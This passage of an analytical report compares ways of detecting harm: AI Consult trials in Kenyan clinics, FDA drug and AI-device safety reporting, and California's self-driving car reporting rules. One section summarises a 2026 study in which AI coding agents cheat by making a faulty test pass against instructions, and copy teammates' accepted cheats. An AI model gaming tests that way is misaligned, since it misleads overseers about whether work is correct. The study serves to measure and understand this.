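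A panel of 108 physicians rated the charts of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The published figures imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Penda's staff, who can file a safety report about any harm or near miss, filed 12 during the study, or one for every 3,300 visits.

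These numbers measure different things, since many of the errors in the charts would never have hurt anyone. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement about treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the staff reports alone could not have shown which group was safer, since seven came from the group with the tool and five from the group without it.

The staff reports were more useful for rare, severe events. Two of them concerned deaths, including that of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen for the infant, but alerts were not reliably visible at that early stage, and Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. The random sample covered only 14% of visits, so it had a 73% chance of missing both deaths. The physicians who rated the charts also knew nothing about AI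 Consult, so they could not have noticed that an alert had failed to appear.

Penda found another fault by watching clinicians at work. In real use, the software had become too slow to give advice in time, which testing before launch had not revealed.

Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who did not have it, which gave a background rate of unresolved red alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians with the tool were largely missing or ignoring its advice. After Penda fixed the software and coached its staff, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

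Patients' behaviour was a poor indicator of errors. Those who got inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who got only appropriate medicine (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected. A company that measured safety by complaints or lost customers might therefore count overprescribing as good care.

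### When reviewers disagree about harmful advice

None of the 12 staff reports described harm caused by AI Consult's advice. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians looked directly for harmful advice in 1,469 records from the previous year and found it in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of these, the advice reached the clinician's final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the most common problem was inappropriate medication and that a follow-up review found no patients who had come to harm.

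Penda's quality team had audited 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult, which came out in 2024, and rated none of the advice unsafe, though one case had too little documentation to assess. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, the chance of finding none in the other 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two reviews. The software may have changed between them, or the reviewers may have had different standards for harm. By the rule of three, Penda's audit would have put the rate of harmful advice below about 3%, but that calculation assumes that reviewers recognise harmful advice.

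*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disagreement in two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated each patient before judging both plans. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also judged the plans from written notes. Neither group of judges knew which plan was the revised one.

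The academic physicians found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had met those 59 patients saw an improvement of only 4 points, which could easily have been chance. The AI's advice led to fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and it didn't help workers find more of the patients who had these conditions. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that the academic physicians may have better understood the long-term risks. But physicians who review only notes can't see symptoms that the health worker never recorded, so their higher ratings may partly reflect better writing rather than better care.

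The same study shows how paperwork can suppress reports. After each visit, health workers could report an AI error, but had to explain it in writing. They reported errors in 0.5% of visits, or three visits. In a survey at the end, 10 of 18 workers said the AI's feedback had contained errors, so at least seven of them had never reported one.

### Following every patient

Later in 2025, researchers ran a second randomised test of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics, with fewer patients but much closer follow-up. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that assistants telephoned all 9,691 patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The assistants did not know which patients' clinicians had used AI, and they called daily if a patient didn't answer. They lost touch with only about 1% of patients, whereas Penda's routine calls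 in the earlier study had missed about 60%.

The trial and the earlier study used nearly the same software in mostly the same clinics, so their counts allow a rough comparison of active and passive methods.

| | Staff safety reports, early 2025 | Follow-up calls and record checks, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits or patients | 39,579 | 9,691 |
| What was counted | Harms and near misses that staff reported | Deaths and hospital admissions |
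| Events | 12 | 33 |
| Events per 10,000 | 3 | 34 |
| Deaths | 2 | 6 |

The active search found about eleven times as many events per patient, even though it counted only severe ones. Part of the gap arises because staff reported events that might be related to care, while the trial counted every death and admission. Independent reviewers concluded that AI Consult had caused none of the 33 events. The trial was useful because it gave them the cases to examine, including any that the clinics would not have heard about.

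The tool's benefits also looked smaller in the calls than in the charts. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance.

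The trial was still too small to rule out rare harms. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the rule of three can exclude a new kind of harm only if it affects more than about 1 patient in 1,600. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the trial's organisers decided not to extend it.

### What tests of single agents miss

Following every patient might still miss an emergent harm, which depends on how cases or systems affect one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one such harm in 17 experiments with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had to write code for problems that each came with several tests. One test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and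 to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

All the agents were copies of the same model and had the same rule against cheating. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which the software marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

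A company that tested its agents one at a time could accurately report a 7% cheating rate and still badly misjudge how they would behave in a team. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did, and its teammates could then copy it. The true chance could be lower than 69%, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

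Usual performance figures such as the pass rate could even improve as cheating spread, because only cheating code passed the faulty test. A high detection rate could also be misleading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The software no longer marked any work as accepted. When honest agents gave no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An audit of randomly chosen agents could have measured the rise, but finding its cause required a record of whose work each agent had seen.

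The effect varied between models and tasks. Fourteen of the experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often cheating starts to spread this way in ordinary use.

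### Experiments on reporting rules

These experiments randomised patients, clinicians or software agents, but none assigned companies to different reporting regimes, so they cannot show how a 24-hour deadline, a fine or a duty to publish would change what companies report. The researchers also wanted to find harms, whereas a company might lose its trial by finding one. A company that could choose its own questionnaire would therefore have a reason to prefer the open question.

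A regulator could test this by randomly requiring some companies in a sandbox to telephone their users and letting others wait for complaints. But a sandbox may have too few companies for this to work. Utah's has only a few that prescribe medicine, and if one of them had a dangerous product, the harm it caused could easily affect the results more than the reporting rules did.

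## Audits of medical safety reports: drug trials and AI devices

No experiments compare reporting rules, so the best evidence on compulsory reports comes from audits, in which researchers reread what companies filed and judge how useful it was. Medicine has the most material to audit. Companies that test new drugs must send urgent safety reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers of medical devices, including AI devices, also report to the FDA.

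### How a serious event becomes an expedited report

Suppose a patient in a trial of a new cancer drug goes into hospital with liver failure. The investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at that site, tells the trial's sponsor, usually the drug company, and gives an opinion on whether the drug caused it. The sponsor then decides whether to send an expedited report to the FDA and to every investigator who is giving the drug to patients. *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), the FDA's draft guide for drug companies, explains the three criteria that an event must meet for a report to be required under a rule the agency adopted in 2010.

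1. The event is serious. It kills the patient or threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there, disables them, causes a birth defect, or requires treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. If either the investigator or the sponsor thinks the event is serious, it counts as serious.
2. The event is unexpected. The investigator's brochure, a summary of what the sponsor knows about the drug, doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or vaguer. If the brochure mentions hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.
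3. There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused the event.

The sponsor makes the final judgment on whether the drug caused the harm. It must report a case to the FDA if it finds evidence that the drug was the cause, and should not report one if it finds none, even if the investigator disagrees. An international guideline recommends reporting if either the sponsor or the investigator suspects the drug, so a company with sites in several countries may have to report a case abroad that the FDA does not want reported.

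The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report, or 7 if the patient died (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). The 15 days start once the sponsor has the information and has determined that it qualifies for reporting, so a sponsor that spends weeks gathering medical records may still meet the deadline.

The more often an event happens without the drug, the more evidence a sponsor needs that the drug caused it. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, is enough, because the condition is rare and drugs are a well-known cause. A ruptured tendon in a young adult is also rare, but drugs seldom cause it, so the sponsor will often need more than one case. A single heart attack in a trial of elderly patients is almost no evidence that the drug caused it, because heart attacks are common at that age.

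The FDA calls events like that heart attack "anticipated" because they would occur among such patients even without the drug. They are also "unexpected" in the legal sense, because the brochure lists only events that the drug may have caused. A death from cancer in a cancer trial is therefore both serious and unexpected. If the sponsor defers to an investigator who suspects the drug, the death will appear to meet all three criteria.

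### An audit of 160 reports

The FDA's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 expedited safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 70 every working day. Jarow, Casak and colleagues, who worked at the agency, reviewed a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged 22 of them (14%) informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016). With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 9% to 20%.

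According to Mezher, 54% of the reports described side effects that the drug's documents already listed, and only 38 reports met all three criteria. Of those 38, 16 described anticipated events, leaving 22 that did not.

These figures suggest that Jarow and colleagues graded the reports by the kind of event they described, rather than by whether anyone acted on them. The share that changed a decision about a trial may well be lower than 14%. But they judged each report separately, and a report that means little by itself can become part of a pattern. This is a weak argument for reporting anticipated events, though, because reports of heart attacks show nothing about a drug unless someone also counts the heart attacks among patients who did not take it.

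If the sample is typical, the office received about 10 informative reports a day and 60 uninformative ones. Jarow and colleagues warn that the uninformative reports can make real dangers harder to detect. This is plausible but hard to prove, since it would require finding a danger that staff missed because they were busy with those reports.

Even a report on the right kind of event can be unreliable. Relias Media's *Study finds adverse reports inaccurate in cancer trials* describes a study that compared serious event reports from trials of a cancer drug with the underlying medical records and found that the reports were too often incomplete or inaccurate.

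### Why the 2010 rule did not reduce the volume

The FDA wrote the 2010 rule partly to get rid of uninformative reports, but the number of reports per drug under investigation rose slightly. In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow said this happened because sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which Duke University runs with funding from the FDA and member organisations, asked the people involved. In late 2014, CTTI (2016) surveyed 28 staff at companies that sponsor cancer trials and 201 at the sites that run them, then interviewed 20 people. Most sponsors called the rule reasonable and thought it could cut uninformative reports. They gave several reasons for not having fully carried it out:

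- They feared that the FDA would inspect or audit them if their reports dropped sharply.
- They worried about lawsuits. If investigators had blamed the drug for an injury and the company had not, a court might conclude that the company was hiding something.
- They were reluctant to overrule investigators, who knew the patients.
- Countries had different rules, and programming the software to follow each of them was difficult.
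- They did not know how large a difference between groups of patients had to be before they should report it.

Nearly all of these reasons make it safer to file a doubtful report than to withhold it, as in Takáts's model of banks that over-report. The burden falls mostly on people other than those who file. Staff at the trial sites said that processing the reports took substantial work, that the reports rarely contained anything they could act on, and that they had not noticed the reports becoming fewer or better over the past year. Some companies had set up electronic portals to make the reports easier to handle, which may have hidden the excess without reducing it.

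The survey has limits because participation was voluntary, the response rate is unknown, and companies may prefer to blame regulators rather than their own habits. But the sponsors' answers fit the trend in the FDA's data, and two companies showed that the legal obstacles could be overcome. One reduced its reports by more than 90% within six weeks, and the other by 50–80%. Both hired more doctors to review cases, trained them to judge causation, reviewed old reports for lessons, and had the support of senior managers. They sent follow-up reports only when they had new information that someone could act on.

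CTTI presents these cuts as best practice, but sending fewer reports does not necessarily mean sending the right ones. If 14 of every 100 reports are informative and a company cuts 90, the 10 that remain cannot include all 14. The first company must therefore have started with a smaller share of informative reports than the FDA's sample, combined several cases into single reports, or stopped sending some that mattered. The two companies also treated "insufficient information" as "unrelated". That rule removes many uninformative reports, but it would also remove an early case of a real side effect if the hospital's records were poor. Only an audit of the cases the companies decided not to report would show whether this happened.

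### Comparing the two halves of a trial

For anticipated events, the FDA wants sponsors to compare totals between patients who took the drug and patients who did not. Suppose 4,000 elderly people join a trial, half of them take the drug, and 1% of people like them have a heart attack each year. If the drug doubles that risk, there will be about 40 heart attacks in the drug group and 20 in the other group after a year. All 60 case histories could look ordinary. But if the drug were harmless, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only a little over 1% of the time.

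The comparison works because the second group provides the background rate of heart attacks. Its members are similar to those in the first group, and the same doctors monitor both groups over the same period, using the same definition of a heart attack. Penda Health's trials of AI Consult had the same advantage.

Comparing totals can bias a blinded trial, where neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug. If the people running the trial find out, they may start to treat the two groups differently. To avoid this, a separate team can look at the results, or the sponsor can predict how many events there will be overall and break the blind only if the total exceeds the prediction. In the example, a sponsor that correctly predicted 40 heart attacks across both groups if the drug did not raise the risk would see 60 and investigate. If it had mistakenly predicted 60, it would have had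 no reason to investigate, even though the drug was doubling the risk.

Small trials remain a problem. With 200 patients in each group instead of 2,000, there would be about four heart attacks among patients taking the same drug and two in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA tells sponsors not to wait for statistical significance if other evidence points to the drug, such as a higher rate at higher doses, a plausible mechanism, results in animals or the same imbalance in several trials. It also says that deciding when to report is almost never a simple matter of applying a planned statistical test. This advice is sensible but leaves sponsors without the clear threshold they told CTTI they wanted.

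The 2010 rule is still in force, and the FDA published the final version of its guide in December 2025. The FDA (2025) says it revised the recommended ways of comparing totals so that sponsors will have less need to break the blind. It also added advice for small research programmes and rare diseases, and withdrew its 2012 guidance. Jarow and colleagues' sample is from 2015, so it cannot show whether these changes have improved the reports. Reporting is inconsistent outside the United States too. In *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, experienced staff at British trials describe differences in safety reporting between sponsors and between regulators.

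### A vaccine withdrawn after 15 reports

Individual reports can work very well when the harm is unusual. For example, the FDA considers even one or a few cases of intussusception in healthy infants informative. In this condition, one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it.

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The vaccine's label mentioned the condition, and government advisers asked for monitoring after the launch.

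By early July 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from doctors, parents and manufacturers, had received 15 reports of intussusception after the vaccine. That number was not alarming by itself, because doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by coincidence within a week of a dose.

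But officials knew that the system received only a fraction of all cases, so a count close to the full background number was suspicious. The timing was also suspicious, since 13 of the 15 cases followed the first of the three doses and 12 began within a week of a dose. Early results from active surveillance in California and Minnesota also suggested a link to the vaccine. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

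A later study by Murphy and colleagues (2001) compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. It estimated that the vaccine caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the pre-approval trials would have contained only one or two extra cases, too few to recognise.

Passive reporting therefore helped to detect a harm that the trials were too small to establish, and it led to a decision within a year of the launch. The harm was easier to detect because the condition was dramatic, has few other causes in healthy infants, and appeared soon after the dose. The trials had also given officials a reason to look for it. Officials knew the number of doses and the background rate, and they could check their suspicion against active surveillance.

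Passive reports still alert the FDA to possible harms. Before it began merging its databases in 2026, the FDA processed about 6 million adverse event reports a year on everything from drugs to pet food. Each quarter, the agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals* lists the possible serious risks that staff have identified from these reports.

### What hospital staff leave out

Voluntary reports do much worse with harms that look like ordinary illness. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm from medical care in the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals: the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems, automatic checks on the codes that hospitals assign to diagnoses and procedures, and the Global Trigger Tool. With the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers search a patient's record for clues, such as an order for an antidote or an unplanned return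 to surgery, and then work out whether care harmed the patient.

| Method | Adverse events found |
|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 4 |
| Automatic checks of codes | 35 |
| Search of records for triggers | 354 |

The three methods together found 393 events, so voluntary reports accounted for about 1%. A hospital relying on those reports would have counted one event for every 200 patients, while the trigger search found nearly one for every two. The search probably missed events too, since Weissman and colleagues found that patients in Massachusetts described about twice as many complications as their records showed.

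In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered, a higher but still low rate. Staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. A stricter duty to report might help with the 25%, but it would do little about the 62% unless it also changed what staff recognised as reportable harm.

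The vaccine and hospital findings conflict less than they seem to. A dozen good reports can be enough to find a new kind of harm, even if hundreds of cases go unreported, but measuring how often a harm occurs requires most of the cases or a known share of them. Hospital staff also see bleeds caused by blood thinners and hospital infections every week, so these stand out less than a blocked bowel in a healthy baby.

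### Reports about AI devices

In the United States, AI devices fall under a passive reporting system that the FDA designed for hardware such as stents and artificial hips. Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or 5 if they must act urgently to protect the public. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) notes that regulators have no separate process for AI. It also lists reasons why people fail to report harm from devices in general: they don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where nobody reports it.

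Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found 943. Two products accounted for most of them. A bioMérieux laboratory machine that identifies microbes had 319 reports, mostly about misidentified organisms, and DarioHealth's home blood glucose monitor had 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown does not support so high a figure, because the four largest product categories contain 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%.

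Most AI devices had no reports at all, which could mean that they were safe, that few people used them or that nobody recognised their failures. MAUDE does not record how often each device is used, which would help to tell these explanations apart. A blood glucose monitor that people use at home every day has many more chances to generate a complaint than software that reads a few scans a week. Babic and colleagues also point out that the two companies may report more diligently than others.

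The number of reports is a poor guide to danger in individual cases too. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor describe user mistakes, such as loading an expired cartridge of test strips. A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither of these near misses seriously hurt a patient, but each is more worrying than a large number of reports about expired strips.

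Manufacturers classified 91% of the reports on AI devices as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two reports as deaths, both involving users of the glucose monitor. A woman reported that her husband had died, and the company later established that his death was unrelated to the device. A man reported his wife's death, but she had many health problems and nothing pointed to the device. The FDA reserves the death category for deaths that the reporter thinks the device caused or may have caused, so both classifications were wrong. Anyone who counted deaths in the database without reading the narratives would have included these two, even though the evidence didn't link either to the device.

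Babic and colleagues also object to the label "injury" on a report about HeartFlow's software, which analyses scans of the heart's arteries, because the software had not failed. A patient with a negative result later had severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure, and HeartFlow traced the error to a human analyst. This objection is less convincing, because the FDA's rules explicitly include user error among the causes of a reportable event, and the patient received a wrong result from a service that combined software and people. In a live AI trial, leaving out every failure that involved a human mistake would hide one of the main ways such systems cause harm.

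Missing information is a more serious weakness because it prevents readers from checking any of these judgements. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, so readers cannot tell whether ten failures happened at ten hospitals or at one hospital with an unusual scanner. The date was missing from 32% of reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, which makes it impossible to calculate how long those failures lasted before someone noticed. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13% for devices in general. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed, as when DarioHealth recorded that one user "refused to troubleshoot" with its staff.

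The FDA now publishes many adverse event reports in real time through a new system. It planned to move MAUDE into that system by the end of May 2026, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described monthly updates that July. Faster publication will not supply the information missing from reports with blank fields.

### Faults that the form cannot describe

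A device report describes what happened to one patient, but some AI faults are visible only across many patients. Suppose software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The software has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives the same 80% estimate for 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. That software is clearly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, so nobody has an event to report.

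Counts of reports also cannot show that software works less well for some groups. Suppose it misses 5% of cancers in most patients but 20% in a minority who make up a tenth of the cases. Among 1,000 cancers, it will miss 45 in the majority and 20 in the minority. If doctors discovered and reported every miss, the FDA would have 65 similar-looking reports, and fewer than a third would concern the minority. To find the fourfold difference in risk, someone would have to divide each group's misses by its total number of cancers, which MAUDE does not hold.

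A device's error rate can also rise over time while its software runs as designed. In covariate shift, the patients change. For example, a company might develop a glucose monitor using data from obese younger men and then sell it to older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes, so the same symptoms or test results no longer imply the same risk. In both cases, each additional error looks like one of the occasional mistakes that everyone already expected.

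Doctors may ignore a tool that has become unhelpful, which protects their patients but also means that nobody files a report. Penda Health would not have found that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved if it had not tracked what happened after every alert.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which people use the device, and on how well it performs, including for different groups of patients. Such reports could reveal drift that a report on one patient never would. But Babic and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers report a change when they are unsure whether it is substantial, and the same habit filled the FDA's cancer office with uninformative reports. Manufacturers also can't report a change in the patient population unless they notice it. Comparing the software's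 predictions with what later happened to patients would be more informative than listing changes, but it would also require hospitals to share patients' outcomes.

### Reports and recalls

If device reports detect real failures, devices with reports should be more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. The researchers searched for reports in MAUDE and for safety notices in 18 European countries, in which manufacturers tell users about a problem and how they are correcting it. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

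| What the search found | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| US report and European notice | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notice only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| US report only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

Of the 77 devices with a report or a notice, companies recalled 21 (27%), about ten times the rate among the others. The other 22 recalled devices, just over half of the total, had neither. Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a report in MAUDE. Ren and colleagues searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports. If they didn't, something else must have prompted the recalls of devices with no report or notice, such as a company's own tests or complaints that never became reports.

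The tenfold difference may overstate how useful the signals were. A European notice announces a corrective action, and a company that recalls a device in the United States may well send its European customers a notice about the same fault. The notice and the recall would then both result from one discovery. Devices with only a US report avoid this problem, and companies recalled them about six times as often as devices with neither a report nor a notice. But devices that are popular or have been on sale for longer have more users who might report a problem or discover a fault that leads to a recall, so part of the association could reflect how much the devices were used.

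It is also unknown whether the reports came before the recalls, because Ren and colleagues recorded only whether a device had ever had a report. News of a recall can prompt users to report problems they had previously ignored. Their statistical model measures the time from authorisation to recall, but it treats any report as if it had existed since authorisation.

Companies also recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study from before launch, compared with 2.6% of those with one. This association could have other causes, such as differences between hardware and pure software, but before the FDA authorised a device, it could already see whether the company had submitted a study.

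Researchers could compare the date of each device's first relevant report with the dates when its manufacturer learned of the fault and when the device was recalled, to see which came first. Kale and colleagues planned to collect event dates, report dates and any recall data in their review of American, British and Australian databases. But a third of AI device reports in MAUDE have no event date, so researchers still couldn't tell how long patients had been exposed before anyone filed those reports.

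## Road tests of self-driving cars

Unlike the FDA's device database, which counts failures but not use, California's reports on self-driving cars covered both. The state legalised road tests in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for cars with a safety driver in 2014 and for driverless cars in 2018. Each company with a testing permit had to report every year how many miles its cars had driven themselves and how often they had disengaged, meaning that the self-driving mode switched off or a person took over. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The DMV announced that total in February 2026 and abolished the disengagement report two months later.

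### How a company could lower its disengagement count

A company could raise its miles per disengagement, a figure that looks like a safety score, without improving its cars. Suppose its cars drive 100,000 miles in the centre of San Francisco and disengage 100 times, or once every 1,000 miles. The next year, with the same software, they repeat those miles and again disengage 100 times. They also drive 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, where they disengage 10 times. The average rises to 1,818 miles per disengagement. The company could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous, or leave out takeovers it judged merely cautious.

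The definition of a disengagement left companies room to decide which ones to count. Under the legal wording given in California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement counted only if the technology failed or if safety required someone to switch it off. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Since the department described its own rule more broadly than the text did, two companies could easily have counted differently too.

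The duty to report disengagements also applied only to testing permits. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. It ran its commercial service under a deployment permit, so it did not have to report that service's disengagements to the state.

Campbell's law predicts that companies ranked by their disengagement figures would be tempted to manage them, but the figures alone can't show whether they did. The DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It objected that the reports mixed real failures with operational decisions and conservative safety practices, so a careful company could look worse than a reckless one.

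The industry had asked for this change. According to the DMV, companies collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more directly linked to safety. Commenters proposed counting system failures instead, and the department agreed. The companies had an interest in the outcome, but the disengagement count was easy to misread.

There was still a case for keeping the reports. They were public, included mileage and covered every company with a testing permit. If a company kept the same routes and gave its drivers the same instructions, a sudden rise in takeovers would have been informative, even if comparisons between companies were not. Precautionary takeovers are also the closest equivalent in road tests to the near misses that aviation deliberately records. The state could have tightened the definition, or asked for video of a random sample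 of takeovers, and kept publishing the results.

### The four measures that replaced it

California's new rules, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, require companies to report immobilisations, system failures and miles travelled for both cars on a testing permit and commercial services. Companies must report hard braking only for cars on a testing permit.

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car stood there, what was tried before a person stepped in, whether the car blocked emergency responders or stopped on railway tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

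Before this, the DMV knew about self-driving cars getting stuck only from social media and news reports, according to the State Assembly. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority described a series of 911 calls about cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night when few people were around, and because most people wouldn't think to call 911 about blocked traffic.

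The largest known case came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. This was an emergent harm, since one stopped car is a nuisance but hundreds can obstruct a city's emergency services. The new question about several cars stopping at once suits such an event, but the legal definition of "immobilised" suits it less well, because it excludes a car that blocks a lane for 50 minutes and then drives off by itself. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, so a repeat of the blackout could produce far fewer than 1,593 reports.

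Braking counts as hard if the car is driving itself on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second, and loses at least 3 metres per second (6.7 miles per hour). The report must give the place, the loss of speed and the type of object that seems to have triggered the braking.

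The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, after other vehicles rear-ended Cruise cars that had braked inappropriately. It closed the investigation in August 2024 after Cruise recalled its software. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022.

A braking report can reveal this kind of fault before anyone gets hit, but the rule has large gaps. It excludes roads with limits below 35 miles per hour, which include many city streets, and it exempts commercial fleets. The DMV also dropped its original plan to make companies explain each event and how they had fixed the cause, because companies would have had to review the events by hand. Without those explanations, anyone reading the reports will have to rely largely on the type of object to distinguish a defect, such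 as braking hard for a shadow, from good driving, such as braking hard for a child.

The third measure in the rules is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. Companies must report each time a test driver takes over because of one. In October 2021, a Pony.ai car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic check had mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. If a test driver took over because of a similar shutdown today, the company would have to report it even without a crash.

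This measure may miss mistakes that involve no malfunction. The old rule covered any takeover needed for safety. Now, if the software works as designed but makes a mistake at a junction, and a safety driver takes over in time, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and that it has nothing to report.

Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 self-driving crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but these counts mainly reflect where the cars drive. Measuring risk requires the number of crashes per mile, and California's old annual report gave mileage only for tests. With mileage from commercial services as well, the state can calculate crash rates for the cars that carry most of the passengers.

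California also gave police a way to report bad driving that causes no crash. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may rely on the company to report its own car's violation. According to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear how police could make sure that a company had forwarded a notice, and the rules specify no penalty for receiving one.

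### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021. The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set limits, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so handing over control just before impact doesn't exempt a company from reporting.

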